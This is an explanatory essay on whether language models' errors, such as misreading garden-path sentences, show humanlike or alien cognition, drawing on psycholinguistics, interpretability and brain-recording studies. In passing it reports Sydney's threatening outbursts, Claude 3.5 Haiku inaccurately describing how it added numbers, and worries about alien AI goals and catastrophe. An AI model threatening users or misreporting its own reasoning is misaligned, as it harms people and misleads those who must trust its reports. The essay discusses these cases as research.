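# Telling alien machine cognition from humanlike cognition by comparing errors

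## Error profiles, garden-path sentences and the claim that models are alien

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, a grammatical sentence whose beginning suggests a reading that its end rules out. The psycholinguist Thomas Bever introduced such sentences to research in 1970, according to *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences*, and experimenters have used them since to study how people read. Typically, they show someone the sentence and then ask, "Did the man hunt the deer?" Many people answer yes, although the grammar doesn't support that answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer yes too. Researchers compare the mistakes of people and models to find out whether the two work alike. Some commentators take a model's odder mistakes as a sign that its reasoning or goals are "alien".

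### How a reader goes wrong

The trouble builds word by word. "While" opens a subordinate clause, so the reader knows a main clause must follow. "The man" is the subject of the subordinate clause and "hunted" is its verb. So far, the verb could either take an object (he hunted rabbits) or do without one (he hunted all morning). The next words are "the deer", and most readers take the deer to be the thing hunted.

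Researchers disagree about why readers do this. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, set out two explanations. In one, readers follow a rule called Late Closure, attaching each new word to the current clause for as long as the grammar allows. In the other, readers weigh several clues at once, such as how often "hunt" takes an object and whether a comma follows it. The verb may be a weaker clue than it looks, since Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, estimated that "hunt" takes an object about 40% of the time on Wikipedia. Under either explanation, the reader reaches "ran" with the wrong structure in mind.

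In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted", which leaves "ran" without a subject. To recover, they have to make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and reinterpret "hunted" as having no object, so that the man is hunting something unnamed. People usually make the first change but often not the second. They end up believing both that the man hunted the deer and that the deer ran into the woods, which no single grammatical structure for the sentence allows. Christianson and colleagues describe this interpretation as "good enough", meaning that it satisfies the reader even though it doesn't fit the words. Their participants were nearly as confident when they wrongly answered "yes" to whether the man hunted the deer as when they correctly answered "no", so guessing doesn't explain the error.

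There is a wrinkle about what counts as wrong here. If a man is hunting and a deer is nearby, it's quite reasonable to suspect that he is after the deer. Amouyal and colleagues concede that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", though they follow earlier experimenters in marking "no" as right. One way around the problem is to compare the sentence with a version that gives the same hint but lays no trap: "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." If people say yes more often after the garden-path version, as they do, the extra yeses come from misreading and not from a sensible guess. Another way is to change the verb. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, and the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is simply no. (Across their full set of such questions, people averaged 37% and the best model 78%, so neither found them easy.)

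### Tokens and surprisal

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers usually then train the model further to act as an assistant. Users see little of this. The research organisation Rethink Priorities observes that chatbot interfaces look like messaging apps, which encourages people to understand the system roughly as they would a human conversation partner.

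Because the model attaches a probability to each possible next token, researchers can calculate how unexpected any word was. The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In an invented example, a model gives "ran" a probability of 1/64 after "While the man hunted the deer". The surprisal of "ran" is then 6 bits, because 64 = 2⁶. If adding a comma after "hunted" raised its probability to 1/8, the surprisal would drop to 3 bits. When a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals add up, so a word made of two tokens with probabilities 1/4 and 1/16 has a surprisal of 2 + 4 = 6 bits.

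Researchers compare surprisal with human reading times, on the theory that people slow down at words they did not expect. But surprisal measures difficulty at a word, not whether the sentence is misread. A model could give "ran" a very low probability and still answer the question about the deer correctly, or expect "ran" and get the answer wrong. A single number may also fail to capture how people respond to an unexpected word. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", for example, "was" forces the reader to drop the idea that the hiker came across a dog. The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study of such sentences. Models predicted fairly well how long readers paused at an unexpected word before moving on, but did much worse at predicting when confused readers would go back and reread.

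### What speech has and text lacks

The deer sentence would probably mislead very few people if it were spoken aloud. A speaker who knows what it means will pause after "hunted" and start "the deer" as a new phrase, so listeners hear the boundary before they can misinterpret the sentence. Pauses, pitch and stress, together called prosody, can show how a sentence is divided.

Writing records the order of words but leaves out nearly all of their timing, pitch and loudness. Punctuation puts a little back. A comma after "hunted" marks the same boundary as the speaker's pause, and Christianson and colleagues list the use of commas among the factors that create or remove a garden path. For a model that has learned from text alone, the comma is just another token, and the pause it stands for is not in the data. So when a person and a model read the same unpunctuated sentence, the person has years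 of experience hearing sentences that the model lacks.

### Equal scores, different errors

Two hypothetical solvers each answer ten questions, five about garden-path sentences and five about sentences with double negatives. Solver A misses four of the garden-path questions, Solver B misses four of the double-negative questions, and they get everything else right. Both score six out of ten, with no errors in common. Someone who saw only the scores would correctly call them equally good readers, but might also assume that they read in the same way, which looks very doubtful.

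An error profile is the pattern of which items a person or model gets wrong and which wrong answers they give, as opposed to their overall score. The wrong answers matter because two solvers can fail on the same item for unrelated reasons. One might say the deer sentence means that the man hunted the deer, and another that the man ran into the woods. Both are wrong, but only the first answer is a mistake people typically make.

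*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) makes the general case for comparing errors item by item, in a study of how people and neural networks recognise images. It argues that two systems can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies, and that accuracy is least informative when both are close to perfect. The same idea appears in arguments about chatbots. When critics complain that models make things up and contradict themselves, defenders often reply that people do too. The newsletter post *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* objects that everyone makes errors of some kind, so it is more useful to ask "which errors, with what patterns?"

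Even a perfect match between error profiles would not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard algorithms for sorting a list. The two algorithms work differently but always produce the same result, so nobody could tell them apart from their output alone.

### Three meanings of "alien"

People who call language models alien can mean quite different things. The most modest claim is that a model gets from a string of words to an interpretation by steps unlike a human reader's. The finding about rereading is evidence for this claim.

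A larger claim is that models get from premises to conclusions by different routes than people do. One contributor to the 2024 forum thread *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* suggested looking at arithmetic. A person who can add three-digit numbers can probably also add five-digit ones, and the contributor suspected that the models of the time made mistakes unlike those of a human at any stage of development. Models have since become much better at arithmetic, but the example still shows how someone might use errors to argue that models reason differently.

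The claim with the most at stake is about goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the worry that training leaves AI systems with strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high marks in training. This worry is a premise of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. Carlsmith thinks the premise may well be true in some form, but warns against accepting it too easily. The test is how far the behavior of the system as a whole departs from that of a more humanlike system. Showing that a model's internal circuits work differently from ours isn't enough.

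Either of these claims can be true without the other. A keen hunter and a lifelong opponent of hunting presumably both stumble at "ran" for the same reason, though they want opposite things for the deer. A chess program and a grandmaster both aim at checkmate but choose their moves by very different methods. So without a further argument connecting reading to goals, evidence that a model reads in a humanlike way isn't evidence that its goals are humanlike, and a strange misreading doesn't show that its goals are strange.

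People switch between these claims. The shoggoth in the thread's title is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that became a popular image for the idea that something inhuman lies behind the friendly assistant. The person who started the thread wanted evidence that a model's "motivation or reasoning system" is very unlike a human's, a phrase that combines two of the claims. One commenter pointed to an earlier debate in which the image sometimes meant that models are psychopathic and sometimes that they think differently from people, and advised dropping the image and examining the claims one at a time.

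### How much an error can prove

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. In probability theory, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

Suppose you start with even odds that a model processes sentences the way people do. The model answers yes to the question about the deer. You judge that this error had a probability of 0.6 if processing is shared and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio is 1.2, so your odds move from even to 6 to 5, and your confidence in shared processing rises from 50% to about 55%. Someone who believed in shared processing would have predicted the error, but it is weak evidence for that belief because it was nearly as likely without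 shared processing.

Anyone who would count the error as evidence for shared processing must also count its absence as evidence against it. Had the model answered no, the two probabilities would have been 0.4 and 0.5, and the odds would have moved to 5 to 4 against shared processing. Carlsmith similarly complains that people who worry about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended) often treat strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easy.

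Weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Thirteen independent errors like the one above would push even odds past 10 to 1, but thirteen garden-path sentences that differ only in their nouns are closer to one observation repeated thirteen times. It is usually more useful to test a case where the hypotheses predict different results. A system that merely associates men, hunting and deer should say yes whichever clause comes first. One that misreads as people do should say yes more often when "the deer" directly follows "hunted". The difference in answers between the two clause orders is therefore more informative than either answer alone, although a system that relied on which words are adjacent might also show a difference.

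The 0.5 is the hardest of these numbers to defend, because "not shared" covers every other way of processing a sentence, and some of those ways would produce humanlike errors more often than others.

Much of the disagreement between the three main views is about that expectation. The essay *llm cognition is probably not human like* holds that humanlike errors are "not much evidence" of similar cognition, since there are many ways to arrive at a wrong answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue instead that people and models make similar errors in everyday reasoning because both rely heavily on matching patterns. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) looks for the source of a model's errors in the problem it has to solve, which depends on its training task, training data and architecture. The views differ on whether human and model errors still agree after controlling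 for accuracy, whether models misread the same sentences as people, and whether models have difficulty with the same things that slow human readers down. They also differ on whether punctuation does for a model what intonation does for a listener, and whether any of these errors is evidence about a model's goals.

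## The case that humanlike errors can come from an unhumanlike mind

Some people expect a system that processes sentences in an unhuman way to make humanlike mistakes quite often anyway, so when a model makes one, they see only weak evidence that it processes sentences as humans do. The 2023 forum post *llm cognition is probably not human like* sets out this view for language models. It begins with the point that a system can predict a process well without working like that process, so a model that is good at predicting human text may have little in common with human thought.

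A programmer can predict what a short program will print by running it in their head. The computer arrives at the same output in a completely different way, by translating each line into machine code and executing the instructions one by one. The author then imagines a model that has only seen log files, the records that programs write as they run. A person might predict the next line of a log by working out what program produced it. A model could instead memorise enormous numbers of logs and fill in the gaps between them, and the author guesses that a GPT-style model would do something closer to that.

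In another of the author's thought experiments, aliens train a model on their own internet. The author leaves open whether it would think like the aliens or like the models we train on our internet, and allows that all capable minds may turn out to work alike. But anyone who expects the alien model to resemble our models already thinks that the network's design matters more than whose writing it learned from.

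### Mistakes in a Python session

The author also looked at real predictions by text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI system, on transcripts of sessions in the programming language Python, where the user types a line and the computer prints the result. In one transcript, the user sets a to 3 and b to 5, swaps them, and asks for a divided by b. The right answer is 5/3, or about 1.67. Someone who overlooked the swap would expect 0.6. Another transcript contains something that no working copy of Python would print, so it has no clearly right continuation. The reader has to guess whether the session is fake or the software has a bug, and whether the bug will happen again.

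The author concedes that a distracted programmer and the model might sometimes give the same wrong output, but thinks they would reach it by "vastly different mechanisms". The model did about as well on this task as a person who isn't concentrating, and some of the questions had no proper answer. Imitation may also play a part, since a system that predicts human text does better if it reproduces people's mistakes.

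Similar skill would explain why two solvers make about the same number of mistakes, but not why they make the same ones. The author's remark that there are many ways to arrive at a wrong answer can also support either side. If many routes lead to 0.6, then an answer of 0.6 reveals little about the route. But if there are many possible wrong answers, two unrelated systems should seldom pick the same one, so a match is more surprising. "Did the man hunt the deer?" has only one wrong answer, so unrelated systems can easily make the same mistake. The argument is much weaker for open-ended questions, where a person and a model could have gone wrong in dozens of ways.

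### Snap judgements

One commenter thought the author had set up the wrong comparison, because asking someone to write down probabilities makes them stop and reason about the program. The commenter thought it would be fairer to ask many experienced Python users for an instant guess. The commenter's theory was that models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, and often do it far better. On this theory, GPT-4 played chess like a tipsy, blindfolded grandmaster in a very fast game, rather than like a beginner trying hard.

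Even if people's instant guesses matched the model's, the model might have picked up careless human errors from its training text. The commenter proposed an experiment that rules this out. A person and an untrained network both learn from the start of a complicated but partly predictable stream of data, which the person hears as sound and the network receives as tokens. The experimenter then checks whether the same later parts are hard for both to predict. If they are, the network can't have copied the pattern from people, because it has never seen anything a person wrote.

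The author replied by imagining that GPT-3 errs like a hasty person and GPT-4 always gets the answer right, and asked whether the kind of thinking had changed between the two. The author found it more likely that both models think in an unhuman way and GPT-4 is better at it. The author also doubted that any experiment comparing only output errors, without examining the mechanisms behind them, would change their mind.

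The commenter was willing to name results that would matter. A model that predicted Python's output perfectly would be doing something qualitatively new. A model that could debug an unfamiliar, complex system by building a detailed understanding of it would refute the snap-judgement theory, provided it did so without tools. (Coding assistants now debug unfamiliar software routinely, but they usually run the code and read what comes back, so they don't meet that condition.)

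Another commenter thought brain research was already evidence against the author's view, and listed fifteen papers comparing language models with the human brain. After skimming some of them, the author accepted that they suggest models resemble the parts of the brain that process language, but said the post was about human cognition as a whole. This is a large concession for garden-path sentences, because those parts of the brain are presumably what cause people to misread "hunted the deer".

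### The actress who stays sober

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a similar conclusion in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each one will say. She has to learn them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict the particular writer of a text and not an average of all writers. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk, even if she later played one of them.

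Suppose that someone keeps adjusting the actress's brain to improve her predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would keep her sober. If she were drunk, she would think sloppily and might confuse Alice with Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the person would learn to avoid adjustments that made her drunk. Similarly, a model that predicts people's accounts of psychedelic trips gains nothing from having a trip itself. A trip might make it expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

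People predict anger in others by letting themselves feel a little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this shortcut works because human brains share a basic structure. A model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it can't use itself as a template. They claim that training a system to predict humanlike behaviour shouldn't be enough to give it a humanlike state of mind, though they don't rule out that some machine could have one.

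The actress argument is about drunkenness and anger, and it applies less well to reading, partly because the actress is human and presumably misreads the same sentences as the people in the bar. Drunkenness makes predictions worse. Taking "the deer" as the thing hunted may well make them better, if that is how such sentences usually go on, so an unimpaired predictor could also stumble at "ran". But still believing that the man hunted the deer once the sentence is over shouldn't help. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, training should gradually remove that belief, unless the model is predicting a person who holds it. People seldom write down their misreadings, though, so a model has few examples to imitate. If excellent predictors keep making this mistake, the actress argument has trouble explaining why.

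### The signs the book offers

The actress example shows at most that a model could be alien behind a human manner. For signs that current models are alien, Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to Chapter 2 of the book. Their companion page, *Resources for Chapter 2*, also refers readers to the book on how different AIs can be from us. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's examples include the tendency of some models to summarise a sentence at its final punctuation mark and threatening outbursts from "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot. The guide doesn't assign either example to a chapter, but it gives both under "Grown, Not Crafted", the title of Chapter 2.

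Summarising at a full stop shows where a model keeps information, but has no obvious bearing on its motives. Sydney's outbursts look more like evidence about motives, but it isn't clear that they are unhuman. When someone offered them as evidence in the forum thread *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, the person who had started the thread replied that being manipulative or nasty is "pretty human". That seems right, since the human writing used to train a model contains plenty of threats.

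Another example, from *jdp reviews iabied*, a critical review of the book, is SolidGoldMagikarp, a "glitch token" that set off bizarre behaviour in some models. One commenter called such cases "incredibly weak empirical evidence" for the book's claims about how AIs will behave in new circumstances, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the many ways today's AIs don't behave strangely. The reviewer replied that the book supports those claims with analogies to evolution, not glitch tokens. If so, the glitches illustrate the claims but are little evidence for them.

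### From a strange error to a different mechanism

The philosopher Robert Long, in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, thinks that errors can support good arguments about models. To make such an argument, someone has to pick out a specific pattern of errors and argue that it suggests the model has, or lacks, some capacity. Long gives the example of the reversal curse, which he takes to suggest that models store knowledge by a "pretty different mechanism" from ours.

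Lukas Berglund and colleagues gave the effect its name in a 2023 paper. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a fictional composer's name followed by the title of a piece, then asked who composed the piece. The models did no better than if they had never seen the fact. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

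This pattern suggests that the models stored only a link from A to B, whereas a person who learns who composed a piece usually seems to store one fact and can recall it from either direction. The models could answer the reversed question when "A is B" was in the prompt, so they didn't lack the logic. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction, so the difference is partly one of degree.

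Later work showed that the curse depends at least partly on the order in which training presents the facts. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, and these models did much better on reversed questions. Long still used the example in an April 2026 version of the post, but the GPT-4 figures describe a 2023 model and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

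In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a different kind of gap, between how a model does a sum and how it says it did. They traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total, while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit had to be 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

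The sum was correct, so comparing answers would have revealed nothing unusual. This is why the 2023 post favored looking at mechanisms. The only mistake was in the explanation, and an unhuman process could easily produce those humanlike words because the training text is full of people explaining how to carry the 1. People also misdescribe how they reached an answer, though Long thinks the causes are probably different.

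Wrong sums would have been a less reliable guide to the model's method than the trace. When arithmetic came up in the shoggoth thread, someone replied that much of the trouble came from tokens, since the software often split numbers into chunks that didn't correspond to digits. The contributor who had raised the example agreed that this played a part, but said it was no reason to think the underlying method was human. Both could be right, because a strange error can come from how a model receives the question even if its method is also strange.

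### Similar ratings, different processing

Someone can accept that models process language differently from people without thinking of them as alien minds with alien aims. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews experiments in which models match or beat people at language tasks but apparently do them differently. He draws no conclusion about the models' goals.

In one of these experiments, people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. Some of the sentences were awkward because the experimenters had passed them through machine translation. The raters saw each sentence either alone or after a picture. When the sentences appeared alone, GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with people's (0.89). After a picture, the models' ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly changed. People's ratings do bunch this way after they read a passage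 of text, even an irrelevant one, so the models reacted to a picture roughly as people react to a paragraph. The experimenters suggest that people can set a picture aside when judging a sentence, whereas a model carries everything in its context forward. This is the kind of argument Long asks for, because it has a specific pattern and a proposed mechanism.

Another of Lappin's cases shows the risk of reading too much into a strange failure. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". Researchers reported in 2022 that several models were almost perfect on such sentences without "near the cabinet" but fell below chance when those three words were added, while people generally coped better. The weakness looked distinctively unhuman, but Andrew Lampinen pointed out that people in these experiments receive instructions and the models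 had received none. Lampinen gave newer models two example sentences before testing them. The smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every structure.

Lappin suggests that some of the differences come from memory. A model can readily access a great deal of earlier text, while people have to filter and forget. Lappin also argues that models reason mainly by recognising patterns, but the evidence for this is weaker. Much of it comes from BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, which were well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared in June 2026.

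### What would count against this view

This view invites the suspicion that no error could count against it. When a model errs as people do, holders of the view call the resemblance superficial, and when it errs in some other way, they call it alien. The reviewer in *jdp reviews iabied* similarly accuses Yudkowsky's circle of "almost unfalsifiable" arguments about what might be hiding inside neural networks, but adds that the book under review drops nearly all of this rhetoric.

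The 2023 post's main claim, that similar outputs don't imply similar cognition, survives the objection. It concerns how much an observation proves, so it doesn't need to predict any errors. But someone who gives little weight to a humanlike answer about the deer can't then treat a correct answer as a sign of an alien mind. To use a stranger error as evidence of an alien mind, they would need a separate reason to think that a humanlike system would rarely make that error.

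The post's title goes further by claiming that models themselves are "probably not human-like". That claim can be tested, at least as the author states it. If matching skill produces matching errors, a person and a model with the same score should share few errors beyond what their scores and the difficulty of the questions would predict. Their errors should also become less alike as models surpass people. In the commenter's experiment with the data stream, the network and the human listener should mostly be surprised in different places. If these predictions failed, the author could still say that the processing was unhuman, but would need another explanation for the shared errors.

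The author doubts that output errors alone could ever change their mind, which is harder to defend. Such errors can't settle how a system works, but the author also said that experiments like the commenter's "could definitely tell us something". If so, the author should be able to name a result that would count against the post. The same applies to evidence from inside the model. The addition finding supports the view only if its holders would have treated Claude carrying the 1 as evidence against it.

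## The case that shared errors come from shared ways of processing

An odd wrong answer can reveal more about how someone did a sum than a right answer, because everyone who does the sum correctly gets the same answer. Suppose a person and a model each miss 30 out of 100 questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about nine misses (30% of 30). If they share 25, their errors must be related.

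Humans and models may get the same questions wrong only because those questions are hard for everyone. People who think that models work somewhat as we do therefore look for pairs of questions that should be equally hard. If swapping one irrelevant word for another makes both a person and a model answer incorrectly, both are probably relying on that word when they shouldn't.

The way brains and models learn also gives some reason to expect a resemblance, even before looking at any errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* starts from predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next and correcting itself. Models are trained in a very similar way, with tokens in place of sensations. On this account, prediction shaped both systems, but neither thinks about prediction when it does arithmetic, and both use ordinary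 steps such as carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to carry the one but actually added in a different way. The same account also implies that the underlying machinery is strange in both brains and models, though, so the addition finding doesn't refute it.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate among linguists, defends the expectation that models and people will arrive at similar mechanisms. Its critics, Resnik and Nair and Phillips, rely on David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They argue that matching behaviour may show only that two systems solve the same problem. In response, the paper cites recent work in which details of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, turned out to be unexpectedly close to theories of human working memory.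 It also discusses Resnik's thought experiment about aliens who learn to write by reading everything humans ever wrote. It doubts that the aliens' brains would have "nothing to teach us", which is a much weaker claim than that they would think as we do.

### Soup, stew and a painting to the north

Studdiford and Lupyan have the most direct evidence from errors. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with a blank and two options. Some problems hid the cause and others hid the outcome. In one of the latter, Ali turns on the stove while the soup is on the table, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In January 2025 they recruited 162 people online and dropped 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. Each person did 55 problems. The researchers later gave the same problems to 46 models, 42 of which had weights that anyone can download.

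People got only 71% right. The model that matched them best, Google's gemma-4-12b, got 61%. For downloadable models, the researchers could also score how strongly a model favoured the right option over the wrong one. A negative score means the model favoured the wrong option. The table gives average scores for eight of the eleven kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Example, with the right answer | People correct | Gemma's score |
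|---|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into an empty cup. The cup is wet. | 92% | 15.69 |
| An action moves an object | Ali tilts the right side of a level seesaw down. The left side goes up. | 88% | 12.02 |
| An action leaves an object unchanged | An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. The glass is dry. | 79% | 2.67 |
| Front and back, far away | Ali faces away from Chicago, then turns 180 degrees. Chicago is in front of Ali. | 75% | 4.51 |
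| An action leaves positions unchanged | Ali is behind the statue and turns around. Ali is behind the statue. | 70% | −0.98 |
| Front and back, nearby | The painting is left of Ali. Ali turns left. The painting is in front of Ali. | 67% | 1.29 |
| Compass directions, far away | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is north of Ali. | 64% | −2.45 |
| Compass directions, nearby | The painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is north of Ali. | 58% | −7.31 |

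The eight kinds rank in almost the same order in both columns of results, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. The correlation was 0.89 across all eleven kinds, counting hidden causes and hidden outcomes separately. Gemma was the best match out of many models, which inflates this figure, but the other models showed broadly the same pattern.

People and models could agree on which kinds of problem are hard simply because some kinds are harder than others, as problems about compass directions are harder than those about wet cups. Comparing problems of the same kind gives stronger evidence. Within each kind, Gemma's scores still predicted which problems people would miss, though less well, and so did the scores of the downloadable models as a group. This held after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how improbable they were under GPT-2, an older model.

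They then wrote new problems that differed only in the object mentioned. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave the correct answer when the object was stew. Gemma's answers to these problems correlated with people's at 0.40, so they accounted for about 16% of the variation. The link is real, but most of what makes one object trickier than another for people remains unexplained.

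It's also debatable whether everyone who missed the stew problem made a mistake. Someone telling this story would probably mention the stove only if it had something to do with the stew, so a reader who assumes that Ali is about to heat the stew is making a sensible guess, as with the man and the deer. If models make the same guess, they share our expectations about stories, which is less surprising than sharing a peculiar error. At least one problem may have a worse flaw. The paper's list of examples has a box to the east of Ali, who turns around, and gives "West of" as the correct answer, although the box is still to the east. If the scoring has the same mistake, some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

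### Were the people paying attention, and were they people?

Random guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, but the researchers tested for it by giving the problems to a second group (70 people according to the main text, 49 according to the methods) and later repeating the ones each person had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. People also had to justify their second answers in writing, and some defended the wrong one. The researchers also report that missing a problem the first time raised the odds of missing it again by a factor of 3.84. That figure is hard to interpret because it requires a comparison with problems people got right the first time, and the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong. People may also have remembered their first answers.

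Another possible explanation for the resemblance is that some participants secretly used a chatbot. If so, participants might split into two groups, one much closer to the models than the other. The researchers measured how closely each person's answers followed those of two models and found no sign of two groups (p = 0.433). However, chatbot use would be harder to detect this way if people and models really are alike. The date of the data is more reassuring, since AI agents that could fill in online surveys on their own were not yet common.

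### Switching off parts of a model

Similar errors can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also studied the models' attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They replaced each head's activity on a problem such as "The painting is North of Ali" with its activity on a slightly different problem. Changing "painting" to "mountain" shouldn't affect the answer, while changing "North" to "South" should. They classified heads that mattered more for the first kind of change as sensitive to content, and heads that mattered more for the second as sensitive to abstract relations.

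Studdiford and Lupyan next switched off attention heads. Without its most content-sensitive heads, Gemma quickly stopped answering like people. Switching off its abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads. The same held on average across 15 models. The researchers conclude that models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people probably match patterns too when they reason about everyday events.

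The experiment makes it unlikely that the model reasons with abstract rules and makes humanlike errors only because of noise. But switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off the others, so part of the lost resemblance may be general damage. The experiment switched off nothing in people, so the claim about them rests on their answers. A reader who thinks that people use abstract rules but run short of time or memory could accept all of the results about gemma. "Pattern matching" is also loose enough to describe two very different procedures.

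The stronger models, GPT-5.2 (87% right) and DeepSeek-R1 (90% right), answered less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often made. This is roughly what one would expect from the 2023 post. But DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, still resembled people in some ways. It wrote more about the problems that people found harder, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and another model's scores.

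### Matching models to brain recordings

Researchers can't switch off parts of a healthy person's brain at will, so they have looked for similarities between recordings of brain activity and models' internal activity. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner measures activity across the brain. The researchers run the same sentences through a model and save its internal activity as lists of numbers. They use some of the sentences to fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's numbers, then test it on the rest. If the formula also predicts brain activity for those sentences, the model's numbers must contain information that is also in the brain.

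In 2021, researchers reported that transformers could predict nearly all of the predictable brain activity (recounted in Dolan, 2026, *Human brains track who did what to whom*). Findings of this kind persuaded the 2023 post's author, at least for the brain's language areas. But a 2024 reanalysis of the same data attributed much of the match to how the original researchers had split their data and to the fact that each brain measurement tends to resemble the one before it.

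*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested the idea more strictly, using recordings from three collections. It fed decoys into the formula. Some were random numbers, and others were the model's own numbers shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words people were hearing. If the shifted numbers predict brain activity just as well, the match has little to do with the words. The model beat a baseline of simple features in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both that baseline and the best decoy. Decoys or other controls could explain all 146 of the final results.

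Jia doesn't rule out a match between models and brains. To test whether the method could find a real match, Jia used one brain recording in place of the model. The method found a match between repeated recordings in one collection, but not between different people in another. The model's raw prediction score was also above zero in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so there was little for the decoys to explain away. The data or the fitting may have been too weak to detect a real match.

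### Who brought what to whom

A model can easily look brainlike on ordinary sentences, because sentences with different meanings usually contain different words. To remove this advantage, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences, in six groups of 18 related ones, for *When word order matters* (*eLife*, 2025, revised May 2026). One was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". In another, the same nouns swapped roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

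Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a powerful fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. They did the same with the numbers from each computer model, then checked whether the pairs that were similar for the brain were also similar for the model. This method avoids fitting a formula. A correlation of 1 would mean that the brain and the model ranked the pairs identically by similarity, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

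Over all 5,778 pairs, every kind of model had a positive correlation with the brain. The picture changed for the 918 pairs from the same group, which share most of their words. In the brain's language areas, the correlations were:

- −0.204 for a model that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order
- −0.045 for the average of five transformers
- 0.047 for a model that represents a sentence as a graph of linked concepts
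- 0.070 for a hybrid that labels who did what to whom, then compares the words in each role.

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Before running the study, the researchers publicly predicted that the hybrid would do best, then the transformers, then the word average, so they didn't choose their explanation to fit the results.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that transformers and brains put sentences together in the same way. Even the highest correlation is tiny. The researchers also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data. A transformer's failure to match the brain recordings is hard to interpret when human judgements of meaning hardly match them either. Fodor and colleagues suggest that comparing two sentences side by side, as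 the raters did, encouraged a different way of reading.

Most of the five transformers were also systems that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers, not chatbots. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any other method they tried. The hybrid also got its labels for who did what to whom from GPT-4, so at least one transformer could work out the roles. Fodor and colleagues accept this, and claim only that transformers don't combine the roles and words into one overall representation as the brain does.

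GPT-4 judged the sentences much as people did, but the transformers' internal numbers matched the brain poorly. If similar judgements can come with different internals, similar errors presumably can too, which weakens the argument that shared errors come from shared ways of processing.

### Did the model just copy us?

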